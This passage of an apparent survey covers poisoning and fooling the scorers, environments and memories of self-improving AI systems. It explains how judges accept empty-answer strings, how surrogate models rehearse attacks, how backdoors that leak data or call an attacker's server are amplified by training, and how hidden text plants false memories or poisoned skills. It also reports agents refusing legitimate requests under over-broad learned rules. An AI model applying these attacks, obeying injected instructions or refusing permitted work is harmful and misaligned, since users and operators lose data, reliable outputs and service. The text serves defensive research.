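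For 22 of 24 combinations of judge and question set, more than 90% of the questions had at least one string that got a false "yes". The average for an earlier list of ten strings was 54% to 72%. The comparison favours AdvJudge-Zero, which had hundreds of strings to try on each question (936 in one case). The median success rate for a single string was 30.3%. The strings were also much weaker when Li and colleagues added them to a wrong solution instead of replacing it. Adding them worked 58.1% of the time on Omni-Judge, at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma judges, and never on two specialised judges.

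Access to the judge's weights did not always help the attacker. A search on Omni-Judge's own model found only 35 genuine attack strings, and each worked on only one question. Strings found on other models fooled the same judge on 96% to nearly 100% of questions in three mathematics sets. The search looks for strings to which the judge's model assigns high probability. For Omni-Judge's model, these were mostly plausible answers, so the search missed flaws that strings from other models exposed.

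The two studies of empty answers also disagree about the specialised judges. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that General-Verifier accepted a blank space on 66.8% of problems in one mathematics set. Li and colleagues report 0% for a judge of the same name on the same set with the same list of ten strings. Different instructions to the judge may explain the difference. A low rate from one test is therefore weak evidence that a judge is safe in another loop.

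### Rehearsing on a similar model

An attacker with a surrogate can make as many attempts as they like without meeting the operator's rate limit. In the normal-error example, let ρ be the correlation between the surrogate's errors and the real judge's, and *m*(*N*) the gain from *N* attempts in the earlier table. The best version on the surrogate then gains, on the real judge, an average of:

ρ × *m*(*N*)

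With 10,000 private attempts and a correlation of 0.65, the gain is 2.5 standard deviations, the same as from 100 attempts on the real judge. With the same number of private attempts, a correlation of 0.4 is enough to match ten attempts on the real judge. A rate limit therefore protects a scorer only if the scorer's errors differ from those of models the attacker can run privately.

Experiments have found both strong and weak transfer. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that injected strings tuned on Llama 3 8B succeeded against Claude 3 Sonnet 88% of the time and against GPT-4 79% of the time. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (2026) reports that small changes to images, calculated on the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, consistently raised the scores GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the images. Li and colleagues tuned strings on a 3-billion-parameter Llama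 judge and used them on a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The share of bad responses that scored at least 4 out of 5 rose from 37.7% to 80.9%.

The style preferences that BITE exploits did not transfer readily between judges, since each judge favoured different edits. Strings that fooled Omni-Judge almost every time fooled General-Verifier on fewer than 4% of questions. But a different attack on General-Verifier succeeded on 32% of problems in one mathematics set, and all five training runs that used General-Verifier for rewards collapsed because it approved unfinished solutions that contained no answer. BadEvolve's poisoned tasks for self-evolving agents did transfer between language models.

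### Poisoned images that honest people approve

*BADREWARD* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on models that generate images from text. The attacker knows part of the scorer and can submit training examples. Many image reward models use an encoder such as CLIP, a public model from OpenAI that turns pictures and text into lists of numbers. A smaller network then turns those numbers into a score. The attack exploits the difference between what people see and what the encoder represents.

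Suppose the attacker wants every picture of an old person to include glasses. They take a good picture of an old man without glasses, *x*₀, and a picture of one with glasses, *x*ₜ. Then they look for an image *x* that minimises:

‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*ₜ)‖² + β‖*x* − *x*₀‖²

Here *g* is the encoder. The first term brings the image's encoding close to that of the picture with glasses, and the second keeps the image looking like the original. The attacker submits the altered image for comparison with a worse one. Honest annotators prefer the altered image because it looks better, and the reward model learns to reward glasses.

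In a blind test of 120 pairs, the majority of three annotators chose the altered image in 91.7% of cases and flagged it as odd in 0.8%. The best of six statistical detectors caught 23.8% of the poisoned pairs when set to reject 5% of clean ones.

Duan and colleagues poisoned 2% of the pairs and tested six combinations of trigger and unwanted feature on two image models, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. On average, the feature appeared in 5% to 8% of pictures from the clean models. After poisoning, it appeared in 67% to 75%, depending on the image model and on whether training used DPO or GRPO. The attack clearly failed only at making Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw cats in a flat anime style, which appeared in just 2% of pictures with GRPO and 16% with DPO. The clean model never drew cats that way, so GRPO probably had nothing to reinforce.

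The attack transfers between image models, but it requires white-box access to the encoder. An earlier version of the paper described the attacker as having no knowledge of the reward model, even though the attack used CLIP to alter the images and the reward model used CLIP to read them. Those experiments therefore don't test what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong encoder. Disguising the images also made the attack less effective, lowering its success rate in the earlier version from 92–100% to 73–83%.

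Duan and colleagues also describe a variant in which the attacker controls the labels and needs no access to the encoder. An attacker who knows the encoder can thus do without control of the labels, by getting honest people to supply the label the attack needs.

### Estimating the environment before attacking

An attacker who controls the rewards may not know how the learner's choices lead to later situations and rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues, whose theorem separates vulnerable from robust targets, also give a procedure for this black-box case. The attacker sees each situation, action and reward, and can replace the reward before the learner receives it.

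In the first stage, the attacker gives false rewards designed to make the target policy look best, and uses the observed results to estimate how each action affects later rewards. The second stage begins once the learner mostly follows the target. The attacker then has a long record of what that policy earns, and uses it to estimate how large a penalty each alternative needs. The attacker keeps these penalties fixed, and slightly corrects the target's rewards to offset the distortion from the first stage.

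A longer first stage gives the attacker better estimates but requires more change to the rewards. The best balance over *T* episodes is a first stage of about √*T* episodes, which keeps the total change on the order of *T*^(3/4). Ignoring constants, that is a total change of 1,000 over 10,000 episodes. An attacker who knew everything in advance would need a total of about 100 against a learner that strays from its best policy √*T* times. Lack of knowledge therefore increases the change required but doesn't prevent the attack, since the average change per episode still shrinks towards zero as *T* grows.

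The theorem's guarantee assumes that the attacker knows the features that describe each action, that the learner belongs to a particular family of algorithms, and that both stages succeed. If the procedure fails, the target may still be vulnerable to a different attack.

### Whether to keep the scorer secret

The nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. For optimisation loops, his principle means an operator should choose a scorer that would withstand an attacker who has its weights. The usual reply is that no current scorer is that strong, and that secrecy at least makes attacks slower and more expensive.

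There is evidence that keeping the scorer secret helps. An attacker who doesn't know a judge's stylistic preferences has to use queries to learn them, and can't run BadReward without the encoder it requires. The estimation procedure also takes more resources than an attack with full knowledge. These benefits last only until the attacker has learned enough, and secrecy doesn't protect against empty answers that fool many judges.

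Many operators also have little about their scorer to keep secret. Anyone can download QRM-Gemma-2-27B, the default scorer in Zhao and colleagues' experiments on prompt optimisation, and CLIP is public too. An operator who uses such a model can hide only its name, and an attacker could test attacks on several popular models at once. A private scorer built on a public model may share some of that model's errors.

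Secrecy can even make decisions worse. In research on strategic classification, people change their behaviour to get a favourable decision, such as a loan. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error caused by hiding the decision rule, and gives conditions under which this price is positive. A lender that publishes its rule can predict how applicants will respond and allow for it, which is harder to do when applicants are guessing the rule. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) finds that when applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules, hiding the current rule can multiply the bound on the lender's mistakes. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work in which applicants learn a hidden rule from people like themselves,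 so groups with less information get worse results.

These models only loosely describe an attacker on an optimisation loop. A loan applicant wants one good decision, whereas a poisoner wants to change the system for everyone, and the operator may not be able to predict the poisoner's response even when the scorer is public. The models do show that keeping the scorer secret has drawbacks as well as benefits.

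Hardening the scorer is more useful than keeping it secret, because it can work even against an attacker who knows the weights. Li and colleagues retrained a Qwen judge with 30 billion parameters on the strings they had found, then searched the new judge for more. None of the 807 candidates worked. In training tests on mathematics problems, five of ten runs collapsed with the original judge and none of ten with the hardened one. The hardened judge withstood only one search method, though, and a new method might succeed. Master-RM accepted almost none of the ten original empty answers, but it accepted at least one of Li and colleagues' strings on 2% to 10% of questions. An operator can reasonably keep a scorer private, but should test it as if the attacker had a copy.

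### What knowledge is worth

Knowledge of the scorer doesn't change the loop by itself, so its value to an attacker depends on what write access they also have. A former employee of the shop who has a copy of the judge's weights can't affect the assistant without some way to change the loop's inputs.

An attacker with full control of the scores would hardly need the weights, so knowledge of the scorer is most valuable to attackers who can influence what it scores but not the scores themselves. The former employee could also give the weights to someone with that influence, so a leak can become dangerous long after it happens.

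## Entry through stored records, tools and earlier training

An attacker can corrupt a loop without writing a query or changing a score. The classification by Zhao and colleagues covers attackers who change the queries or the scores, and what those attackers know. But each update also depends on the current system, θ, and its responses. Someone may have tampered with the starting model before the loop began. If the system browses the web or uses tools, whoever controls a page or a server can influence its responses. And if the operator stores the batch before training on it, an outsider may be able to add records.

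### Honest rewards that strengthen a planted habit

In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues combined a tampered starting model with control of a server. The attacker adds examples to the data for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate sample answers. In each example, the assistant forwards the user's question to the attacker's server and uses the reply. After this stage, the model consults the server in at most 0.2% of its answers. The operator then runs GRPO with problems and scores that the attacker has not tampered with, while the server returns correct answers.

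GRPO compares answers to the same question, so it rewards whatever separates the correct ones from the rest. Suppose one of 16 answers consults the server and is correct, and 4 of the 15 unaided answers are also correct. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.5 and each wrong one about −0.7, so the unaided answers average about −0.1. On a problem the model can't solve alone, the answer that consults the server is the only correct one and gets about +3.9. If all 16 answers are correct, the update changes nothing. Training therefore reinforces consulting the server mainly on problems the model finds hard.

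Lai and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The share of answers for which the model consulted the server rose from 0–0.2% to 40–98% on training questions, and to 13–30% on questions from two other datasets. The 98% came from one run with Haiku. Three runs with different random seeds reached 40–65%, so 98% may not be typical.

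The operator would have seen training go unusually well. In one run with Qwen, accuracy rose from 44% to 97%, while the share of answers for which the model consulted the server rose from 2% to 97%.

As evidence for the mechanism, Lai and colleagues report that answers using the server began to have a higher advantage than other answers around step 80, before the model consulted it often. They also report that the rate of server use was exactly 0% for the first 144 steps, which can't be true if some answers had already used it. The early calls were probably too rare to show up in the measured rate.

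The attack needs a few such calls to get started. At the settings listed for Qwen, each step samples 64 answers, so a model that calls the server once in 1,000 answers would do so about every 16 steps. A model that calls it once in 100,000 answers would probably make no calls in a 600-step run. Too few calls may be why the attack failed when Lai and colleagues repeated the 600 steps from a model fine-tuned with a poison rate of 2%. The 2% figure is a poor guide to how much poison an attacker needs, because they also state that poisoned examples made up less than 1% of the fine-tuning data and don't explain the difference.

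With a trigger, the attack needs fewer poisoned examples and is harder to notice. In Qwen, a backdoor that responded only to a common instruction for multiple-choice questions needed 40 to 45 poisoned examples, while one that applied to every question needed about 3,000. On held-out questions, the model consulted the server about 30% of the time when the instruction was present and never when it was absent.

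The experiments gave the attacker two large advantages. The server held the correct answer to every training and test question, because the questions all came from public datasets, and the training environment let the model run commands and reach the internet. If an operator wrote its own problems, the attacker would have to solve them better than the model does, which would be difficult against a leading model.

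### Adding a message to the correct answer

The server can also attach extra material to its answers. Reinforcement learning normally trains on the model's own words, not on what a tool returns. But if the model copies the extra material into its reply, the reward for the correct answer reinforces the copied text too.

In one test, the server added a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer and an instruction to repeat it. On 103 held-out questions about which printer to buy, Qwen's mentions of that brand rose from 7% to 68%. When the server supplied insecure code instead, the share of insecure answers to programming questions rose from 6% to 72%, counting only answers in which the model had not contacted the server. That share stayed at 2% in a model without the poisoned examples. A third model, Nemotron-3-Nano, was much less affected, with an increase from 12% to 22% at most.

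Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the recommendation, replying in one case, "I won't copy that message about Bambu Lab." It still sent users' questions to the server, so its safety training prevented the planted advertising but not the leak. The published tests don't show whether it would have refused the insecure code, which looks less like an attempt at manipulation.

### Pages and tools that teach an agent

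In those experiments, honest rewards strengthened the habit because the habit raised the score. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested a backdoor that didn't affect the score in *Malice in Agentland*. Their agent leaked customers' data whenever it saw a trigger, but still completed its task. After they trained it with GRPO on 200 clean tasks, task success rose from 35.4% to 45.3%, while the leak rate barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. The clean tasks never contained the trigger, so the agent never leaked anything during training, and the reward would not have penalised a leak anyway. An operator therefore can't rely on clean training to repair a bad starting model.

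Boisvert and colleagues also planted backdoors through the environment, meaning the web pages and tools an agent works with. Developers often train a small agent on records of a stronger agent's work. The attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's reply, the stronger agent follows them, and the record of its work becomes a training example for the small one.

| Setting | Share of records poisoned | Small agent obeyed before training | Small agent obeyed after training |
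|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service with tools | 5% | 17% | 100% |
| Web browsing | 2.3% | 41% | 92% |

The agent was already vulnerable to the hidden instructions that served as the trigger, and training made it much more vulnerable to this prompt injection. The increase therefore measures the attack better than the final rate does.

Screening the records helped only partly. The best of four safety models found 69.3% of the poisoned web records with no false alarms, which would leave more than 370 of the 1,242 undetected. Boisvert and colleagues consider that more than enough for an attack. Their tests don't settle whether it is, because the number left falls between 225, the fewest poisoned records that had any effect, and 454, which gave a success rate of 99.1%.

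The environment can also include other agents. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes an attack on developers who train their agent alongside agents from third parties. The attacker corrupted 3% of the data through ordinary interactions, without access to the rewards, and reached a peak success rate above 90%.

### Writing the records a self-evolving agent learns from

The task-only attackers in BadEvolve had to get the agent to produce a bad record. Lin and colleagues point out that two other attacks assume the attacker can write directly to the evolver's experience. That assumption is realistic for a system such as SkillClaw, which turns the pooled sessions of many users into shared skills.

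*When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such attack, PoisonedEvolution. The attacker can read the current skill but can't see other users' records or the evolver's instructions. They submit records in which an unwanted action, such as sending data to an outside address, appears to be the reason a task succeeded. With 3 attack records in a batch of 30, SkillClaw wrote the action into a skill in 546 of 600 trials (91.0%). Trace2Skill, which analyses successes and failures separately, did so in 369 of 600 (61.5%).

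The number of attack records mattered more than their share of the batch. In tests with one evolver, a single attack record among 30 succeeded in 5 of 25 trials, two records in 21 and three in all 25. Three records among 100 still succeeded in 22 of 25. The evolver looks for recurring patterns, so a second matching record makes the action look like a lesson rather than an accident. Linking the action to the outcome also mattered. An action that appeared at one point in the records without such a link got into the skill in 8 of 25 trials.

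These figures count unwanted text in a skill file, not harm. The researchers used harmless stand-ins, which they never ran, and switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks.

The second attack comes from *SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which mainly found that turning a poisoned record into a skill can hide the attack. A language model flagged 98.5% of the poisoned records as malicious, but only 11.4% of the skills that a system called SkillX extracted from them. Part of that drop may be an artefact, because SkillX made 264 skills from 65 records, about four each, and some of those skills may not have contained the harmful step. A second system, Anything2Skill, gives a fairer measure because it made about one skill per record, and detection there still fell from 100% to 44.4%.

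Ying and colleagues also report attack success rates of 56.2% for SkillX and 89.2% for Anything2Skill, but these rates are weak evidence about real deployments. The researchers count an attack as successful when the system selects a skill that a detector considers harmful, whether or not an agent acts on it. Of the 356 skills in the SkillX library, 305 came from poisoned records, so even a random choice would usually have picked one of them. Every skill in the Anything2Skill library came from poisoned records.

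Skills set off the attack in 10 of 25 tasks before the researchers deleted the poisoned records and in 8 of 25 afterwards, which gives the reported persistence of 80%. Deleting the records did not change the skill library, so the small difference is probably due to chance. An operator who removes a bad record still has to find every skill that came from it.

### False memories from a document

Many assistants keep notes about each user and consult them in later conversations. Assistants update these notes without a score, so an attacker has no feedback to corrupt. Luo and colleagues distinguish earlier attacks on agents' memories by whether the attacker writes to the memory directly, sends queries or plants outside content for the agent to read.

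*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls only a document, web page or code repository that the user asks the assistant to read. Hidden text in that material leads the assistant to save a false fact about the user, such as a preference for a brand or for sending backups to a certain address. In the terms used for the fake reward attack, the attacker has nominal access to a document and effective access to the assistant's memory.

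When the model managed its own memory, false preferences and beliefs got into it 99.8% of the time with GPT-5.5 and 64.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. For memories meant to cause harmful actions, the rates were 91.5% and 6.5%. Agents acted on a planted memory in 60% to 89% of tests when a later task was related to it, compared with 6% to 17% when the task was unrelated. The full attack, from reading the document to acting on a related task, succeeded 60% to 66% of the time on four of five models and 3% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

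Instructions to the assistant were an uneven defence. Pulipaka and colleagues used GEPA, the prompt optimiser, to write a rule telling the assistant to save only what users request in their own messages, then tested the rule on 100 new attacks.

| Model | Attacks that wrote to memory, simple warning | Attacks that wrote to memory, optimised rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.94 | 0.38 |

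Both models still carried out every genuine request to save something. Unfamiliarity with the rule can't explain the weaker result for Kimi-K2.5, because GEPA had tuned the rule on that model. With the rule in place on the later Kimi-K2.6, one attack succeeded 6.2% of the time, but an attack adapted to the defence succeeded 64.6% of the time, so an operator who changes models has to test such a rule again.

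### Three kinds of access to add

A complete threat model has to list three kinds of write access besides queries and scores.

| Write access | What the attacker changes | Who may have it | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint (the saved model from which the loop begins) | θ before the first update | Publisher of a model or of fine-tuning data | Check where the model and its data came from |
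| Environment | What the system reads or receives while it works | Owner of a website, tool or server | Restrict network access during training |
| Stored record | Experience or memories awaiting later use | Any user of a shared pool | Record who wrote each entry |

An attacker may need more than one of these entry points. Lai and colleagues' attack needs both the poisoned checkpoint, so that the model contacts the server, and the server itself, so that contacting it earns reward.

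Restricting the network is the simplest way to stop that attack. If the training environment can reach only approved addresses, a call to the attacker's server returns no answer and gains no advantage. The operator can also log the blocked attempts. This is more reliable than asking a model to spot the calls in transcripts. In a sample of 409 responses, the safety classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged 13, none of which had contacted the server, and only one of 22 flags from a language model auditor was correct. However, agents that learn by browsing need wider access, and an approved website can still contain hidden instructions.

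Checking a checkpoint's origin means tracing its fine-tuning data as well as its publisher, since an honest publisher may have trained it on poisoned examples. Testing the checkpoint is a weak substitute. If a model contacts the server in 0.1% of answers, a 500-question test has only about a 39% chance of detecting this. The operator should repeat the test after reinforcement learning, when the behaviour may be far more common. A detector that examines weight changes caught every attack in Boisvert and colleagues' tests, but it also flagged at least 97% of harmless tasks.

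*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends saving the source, time, author, supporting evidence and history of every memory. An operator who deletes a bad record can then also find the skills that came from it. This information has to survive when a model condenses several records into one. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) introduces a test of this, which changes only the authority of a claim's source and checks whether the stored memory preserves the difference.

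An operator who knows who produced each record can also require independent support before a lesson becomes a skill. Chen and colleagues tested a rule that required evidence from at least three users and three distinct groups of records. It blocked all 25 attacks that came from a single group and accepted the one genuine lesson they tested. An attacker with several accounts and varied wording might still get past the rule. A skill that is already poisoned could also defeat it, because honest users' agents would follow the skill and produce records that seem to confirm it. To discount those records, the operator would need to know which version of the skill each agent was using.

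## Defences that do not depend on the channel

Many defences protect only one channel. Highlighting shows where a customer's query ends, checks with known answers catch dishonest annotators, and Bait tests a customer's reward function. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that guarding one channel shifts attacks to another. Other defences act on the batch, the scores or the finished update, so they can work against several kinds of attacker.

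### Testing each update before installing it

The operator can run every proposed prompt, skill or set of weights on test requests and reject it if it does worse than a trusted version. The operator doesn't need to know how the attacker got in, but this defence only works if the attacker can't change the test and the test covers the behaviour the attack changes.

The size of the test determines how small a change it can detect. Zhao and colleagues measured the ASR on 300 held-out requests, and in their main runs it started at 0.07, or 21 harmful replies. The standard error, the typical size of a chance error, is:

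√(0.07 × 0.93 / 300) ≈ 0.015

The fake reward attack with 10% harmful queries peaked at 0.18, a rise of more than seven standard errors, which is clearly real. A rise to 0.08 would mean only three more harmful replies and could easily be chance. The operator would need about 2,600 test requests for a rise of one percentage point to equal two standard errors.

Frequent testing also causes false alarms. A rule that rejects any update more than two standard errors above the start would reject about 2% of harmless updates, or roughly one update in a 50-step run.

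Comparing each version only with the previous one lets an attacker move the system in small steps, so *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* recommends tracking safety across generations. For example, four rises of 0.025 would each pass a limit of 0.03, but together they would take the ASR from 0.07 to 0.17. If the operator compared every version with the original and kept the same limit, the second rise would fail the test.

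A test won't catch a backdoor if it doesn't contain the trigger. In Luo and colleagues' tests on SkillOpt, agents solved 43.9% of clean tasks after the attack and 47.2% without it, a difference of six tasks in 180 that could easily be due to chance. Testing on real traffic helps little if the trigger is rare, because the trigger probably wouldn't appear in the test, and if it did, one bad reply would hardly change the average.

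### An update test under attack

In *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, Noor and Jiang (2026) tried an update test on SED (Self-Evolving Defense), a system that protects an agent by learning security rules from attacks. The attacker hid an instruction in material the agent would read, telling it to add an outsider to a private Slack channel. The agent obeyed, SED's judge correctly marked the episode as harmful, and SED wrote a rule to prevent a repeat. The rule was often too broad, so the agent began refusing legitimate requests to add or invite people.

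One such episode reduced a Nemotron agent's success on legitimate requests from 50 out of 50 to 18 out of 50. The agent still resisted all 60 attempts at the original attack and completed every unrelated task. The rule would have passed a test that measured only safety, so an update test also needs to include ordinary requests similar to whatever the update restricts.

For each new rule, Noor and Jiang's test uses a language model to write eight legitimate requests for the same kind of action. The software then checks whether the rule exempts requests from the user, and a model judges whether the rule would block any of the eight. If the rule is too broad, SED gets two attempts to narrow it without losing the ability to detect the original attack. For comparison, Noor and Jiang also gave SED a matching harmless example they chose by hand.

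| Defence | Legitimate requests completed, Nemotron | Legitimate requests completed, GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 44% |
| Harmless example chosen by hand | 82% | 72% |
| Automatic test of each rule | 88% | 60% |

The test clearly helped Nemotron. The evidence for GPT-OSS-120B is weaker, because its 16-point gain is no larger than the difference between two sets of undefended Nemotron runs (36% and 52%). The GPT-OSS percentages also don't fit the described method of running two tasks ten times each, since 44% of 20 is not a whole number.

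With the test in place, only one of 25 rules remained too broad, but half of the Nemotron runs still refused at least one legitimate request. Noor and Jiang saw agents refuse requests that a correctly written rule allowed. An operator therefore has to test the agent's behaviour under the new rule as well as the rule itself.

The attack works only on agents that obey the hidden instruction. GLM-5.3, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each resisted all 16 attempts, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. But SED's judge sometimes marked harmless actions, such as adding a colleague, as attacks, so the same overly broad rules can arise without an attacker.

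### Returning to an earlier version

Rollback replaces a bad version with an older one. It works only if someone notices the problem and the operator still has a version from before the attack. OpenAI used rollback to undo the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

An attacker can defeat rollback by staying hidden long enough. Suppose the shop installs a new prompt every night, and each night's test has a 10% chance of exposing a backdoor. Discovery takes ten nights on average, but has about a 4% chance of taking more than 30. A shop that kept only its last 30 versions would then have no clean copy. Prompts and skills are small enough to keep indefinitely, whereas copies of a large model's weights need much more storage.

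Waiting for clean data to repair the system is a poor alternative. Luo and colleagues' backdoor survived five clean updates. In Noor and Jiang's tests, later harmless use raised success on legitimate requests to about 60–65%, but the bad rule stayed in memory.

Rollback also leaves the skill open to the same attack. If the poisoned records are still in the pool, the next update may poison the skill again. An older skill is not necessarily harder to poison. Luo and colleagues attacked skills that had been through as many as five clean updates, and the attack still succeeded on 38.3% to 46.1% of triggered tasks. The operator therefore has to remove the suspect records before rerunning the later updates, which requires knowing where each record came from.

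### Limits on each source

A cap on how much any account can contribute works for queries, votes and stored records alike. Suppose one customer submits 60 of the 200 queries in a batch, or 30%. If the shop accepts at most two queries per account, that customer's share falls to about 1%. To get back to 30% of a 200-query batch, the attacker needs:

accounts = share wanted / share allowed per account = 30% / 1% = 30

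The cap thus forces the attacker to obtain 30 accounts. This is easy if accounts are free, but costs €600 if each requires a €20 purchase.

Even a small share of records from an attacker can be too much when the loop looks for repeated patterns. If each account could contribute only one record to Chen and colleagues' batches of 30, a second fake account would raise the attack's success rate from 20% to 84%, and a third to 100%. A percentage cap can be worse, because a 3% limit allows three records from one account in a batch of 100, which was usually enough for the attack to succeed. With one record in 100, the attack failed in all five trials.

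Chen and colleagues' rule requiring three users and three groups of records is stronger because it measures how varied the support for a lesson is. It also rejects a lesson if one source dominates the evidence, and penalises records with very similar wording. However, the operator in the experiment was assumed to know already which records belonged together. In practice, the hard part is detecting that several accounts belong to the same attacker.

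Caps also need to cover longer periods, since an attacker who supplies 1% of every 200-query batch will have supplied 100 queries after 50 batches. Caps do nothing against someone who controls the only source of a signal, such as an attacker who has hijacked a scoring service.

### Combining several scorers

When several scorers judge each response, taking the median (the middle score) limits the influence of an attacker who controls one of them. Suppose three scorers return 0.2, 0.3 and a falsified 10. The mean is 3.5, far above both honest scores, but the median is 0.3. If the attacker reports 0 instead, the median is 0.2. One false score can move the median anywhere between the two honest scores but not beyond them. With five scorers, two false scores can't move the median outside the range of the three honest ones.

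The attacker keeps some influence because honest scorers disagree. By always reporting a very high score, the attacker makes the median equal to the higher of the two honest scores. If the honest scorers' errors are independent and normally distributed, the median is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average. An attacker who does this only for responses they want to encourage can bias the loop without sending any score outside the normal range.

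The median offers little protection if the scorers have the same flaws. Suppose each of three scorers wrongly approves 10% of bad answers. If their mistakes are independent, at least two of them, and therefore the median, will approve 2.8% of bad answers. If about half of each scorer's mistakes are common to all three, the figure is about 5.7%. If all their mistakes are the same, it is 10%, no better than a single scorer. The empty answers that fooled judges from several companies suggest that buying from different suppliers doesn't guarantee independence. If all three scorers come from one supplier, someone who breaks into its servers may also be able to change every score.

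Zhao and colleagues proposed flagging cases where independent metrics disagree strongly, but did not test this. Their results suggest the approach could be difficult because honest scorers may use different scales. In the runs on harmful queries, the default helpfulness score started at 0.55 and averaged 0.61, while the alternative helpfulness score started at −1.67 and averaged 3.68. Comparing how the scorers rank the same responses would avoid this problem. Taking the median of their scores would also require a common scale.

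Scorers that have not been tampered with may also disagree on the very requests an attacker would use, as the opposite effects of these two scores on safety suggest. An alarm based on disagreement might therefore give false positives. The operator would need to measure the usual level of disagreement for each type of request before setting a threshold.

Using several scorers doesn't help when all their scores are genuine but the optimiser reads a fake score in a query. It also doesn't catch an attack that leaves the scored result correct, such as one that makes a spreadsheet agent add an extra entry to a sheet nobody checks.

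### Signed scores and recorded origins

A digital signature lets the loop check who sent a score. The scorer signs each score with a secret key, and software at the update step checks the signature with the matching public key. The signature should cover the query, the response, the score and a serial number. Otherwise, an attacker could attach a genuine high score to a different response or resend an old score.

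If the key is secret, a valid signature proves that the key's holder issued that score for that response and that nobody changed it on the way. This would stop an attacker who alters rewards as they pass between programs. Jun and colleagues identified a vulnerability to such changes in commercial systems.

The signature doesn't prove that the score is right. An intruder on the scoring server may be able to use the key, a dishonest annotator can sign a false judgement, and an honest judge will sign its mistakes. Signatures also don't protect against a customer who writes the reward function, because that customer is the authorised source. A language model may treat an unsigned fake score in a query as real, so software has to check the signatures.

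Records of origin have a similar limit. Chen and colleagues write that "Authentic provenance is not trustworthy provenance." A poisoned skill does come from the operator's own evolver, so a check of who wrote it finds nothing wrong. They recommend keeping the records that support or contradict each lesson, along with the groups of users behind those records, the evolver's version and the exact change to the skill, so that an operator can judge whether the evidence was independent.

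When a claim is unsigned, a scorer can check it against what the agent did. Noor and Jiang put ten false reports of harmful actions into tool outputs, in forms such as audit logs and API receipts, and SED's judge rejected all of them. This is encouraging, but ten successes are consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 26%.

### Guarantees against attackers who adapt

A proof can cover every attack within stated limits, including attacks that researchers have not tried in experiments. Most earlier guarantees assume that the attacker poisons a dataset once, before training. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who watches the system learn and chooses each poisoned example in response.

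In their model, the learner updates its parameters θ after every example. With a fixed probability ε, the attacker supplies the example; otherwise it comes from honest data. The attacker can see everything that has happened so far and choose any example *z* within a permitted range. The theorem limits the damage this attacker can do on average in the long run:

average damage ≤ max over θ and *z* of [damage(θ) + expected λ(θ after the update) − λ(θ)]

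Here λ is any function of the parameters that the operator chooses. When the changes in λ are averaged over many updates, all but its first and last values cancel, and the effect of those two shrinks towards zero. This leaves only the average damage. Every choice of λ gives a valid limit on that damage, so the operator looks for one that makes the limit as low as possible.

For example, suppose the shop keeps a running estimate of customer satisfaction on a ten-point scale, and each new rating moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards it. Honest ratings average 6, and the attacker supplies 5% of ratings. Let *e* be the estimate's error and *z* the attacker's rating minus 6, so *z* is at most 4. After one update, the expected error is 0.9*e* + 0.005*z*. If the damage is *e* and λ is 10*e*, the expression in brackets becomes:

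*e* + 10(0.9*e* + 0.005*z*) − 10*e* = 0.05*z* ≤ 0.2

The estimate can't average more than 6.2 in the long run, however the attacker times the false ratings. An attacker who always gives 10 reaches 6.2, so adapting brings no advantage in this case.

Bose and colleagues used such limits to choose a learner's settings, balancing ordinary accuracy against the guaranteed worst case. They calculated limits for poisoning rates of 1% to 5%. On image classification, the damage from three kinds of attack stayed below the limits.

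They then applied the method to reward learning with HelpSteer, a public dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They used a fixed language model, BERT, to turn each prompt and reply into numbers, and kept the 30 directions in which the examples varied most. The reward was a weighted sum of those features, fitted separately to ratings of helpfulness and correctness. Well-chosen settings gave a lower guaranteed limit on damage than poor ones.

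This reward model had 31 adjustable weights, including a constant term, while the default scorer in Zhao and colleagues' experiments has about 27 billion parameters. The calculation depends on the model being linear, and Bose and colleagues leave deep learning to future work. Their limit applies to the reward model, not to a chatbot trained with it. It covers average damage over time, so brief periods of serious harm are still possible, whereas ΔASR measures the worst moment. Bose and colleagues tested low poisoning rates, which don't cover an attacker who controls every score.

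Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, prove a guarantee for a fixed dataset in which an attacker has reversed up to *K* labels. They use their earlier finding that the effect of reversing a label in a log-linear model can be calculated in advance. Their method, Trim-K, removes the *K* comparisons whose reversal would have the largest effect, without trying to identify which labels are false. Any reversed labels that remain have smaller effects than the removed comparisons could have had.

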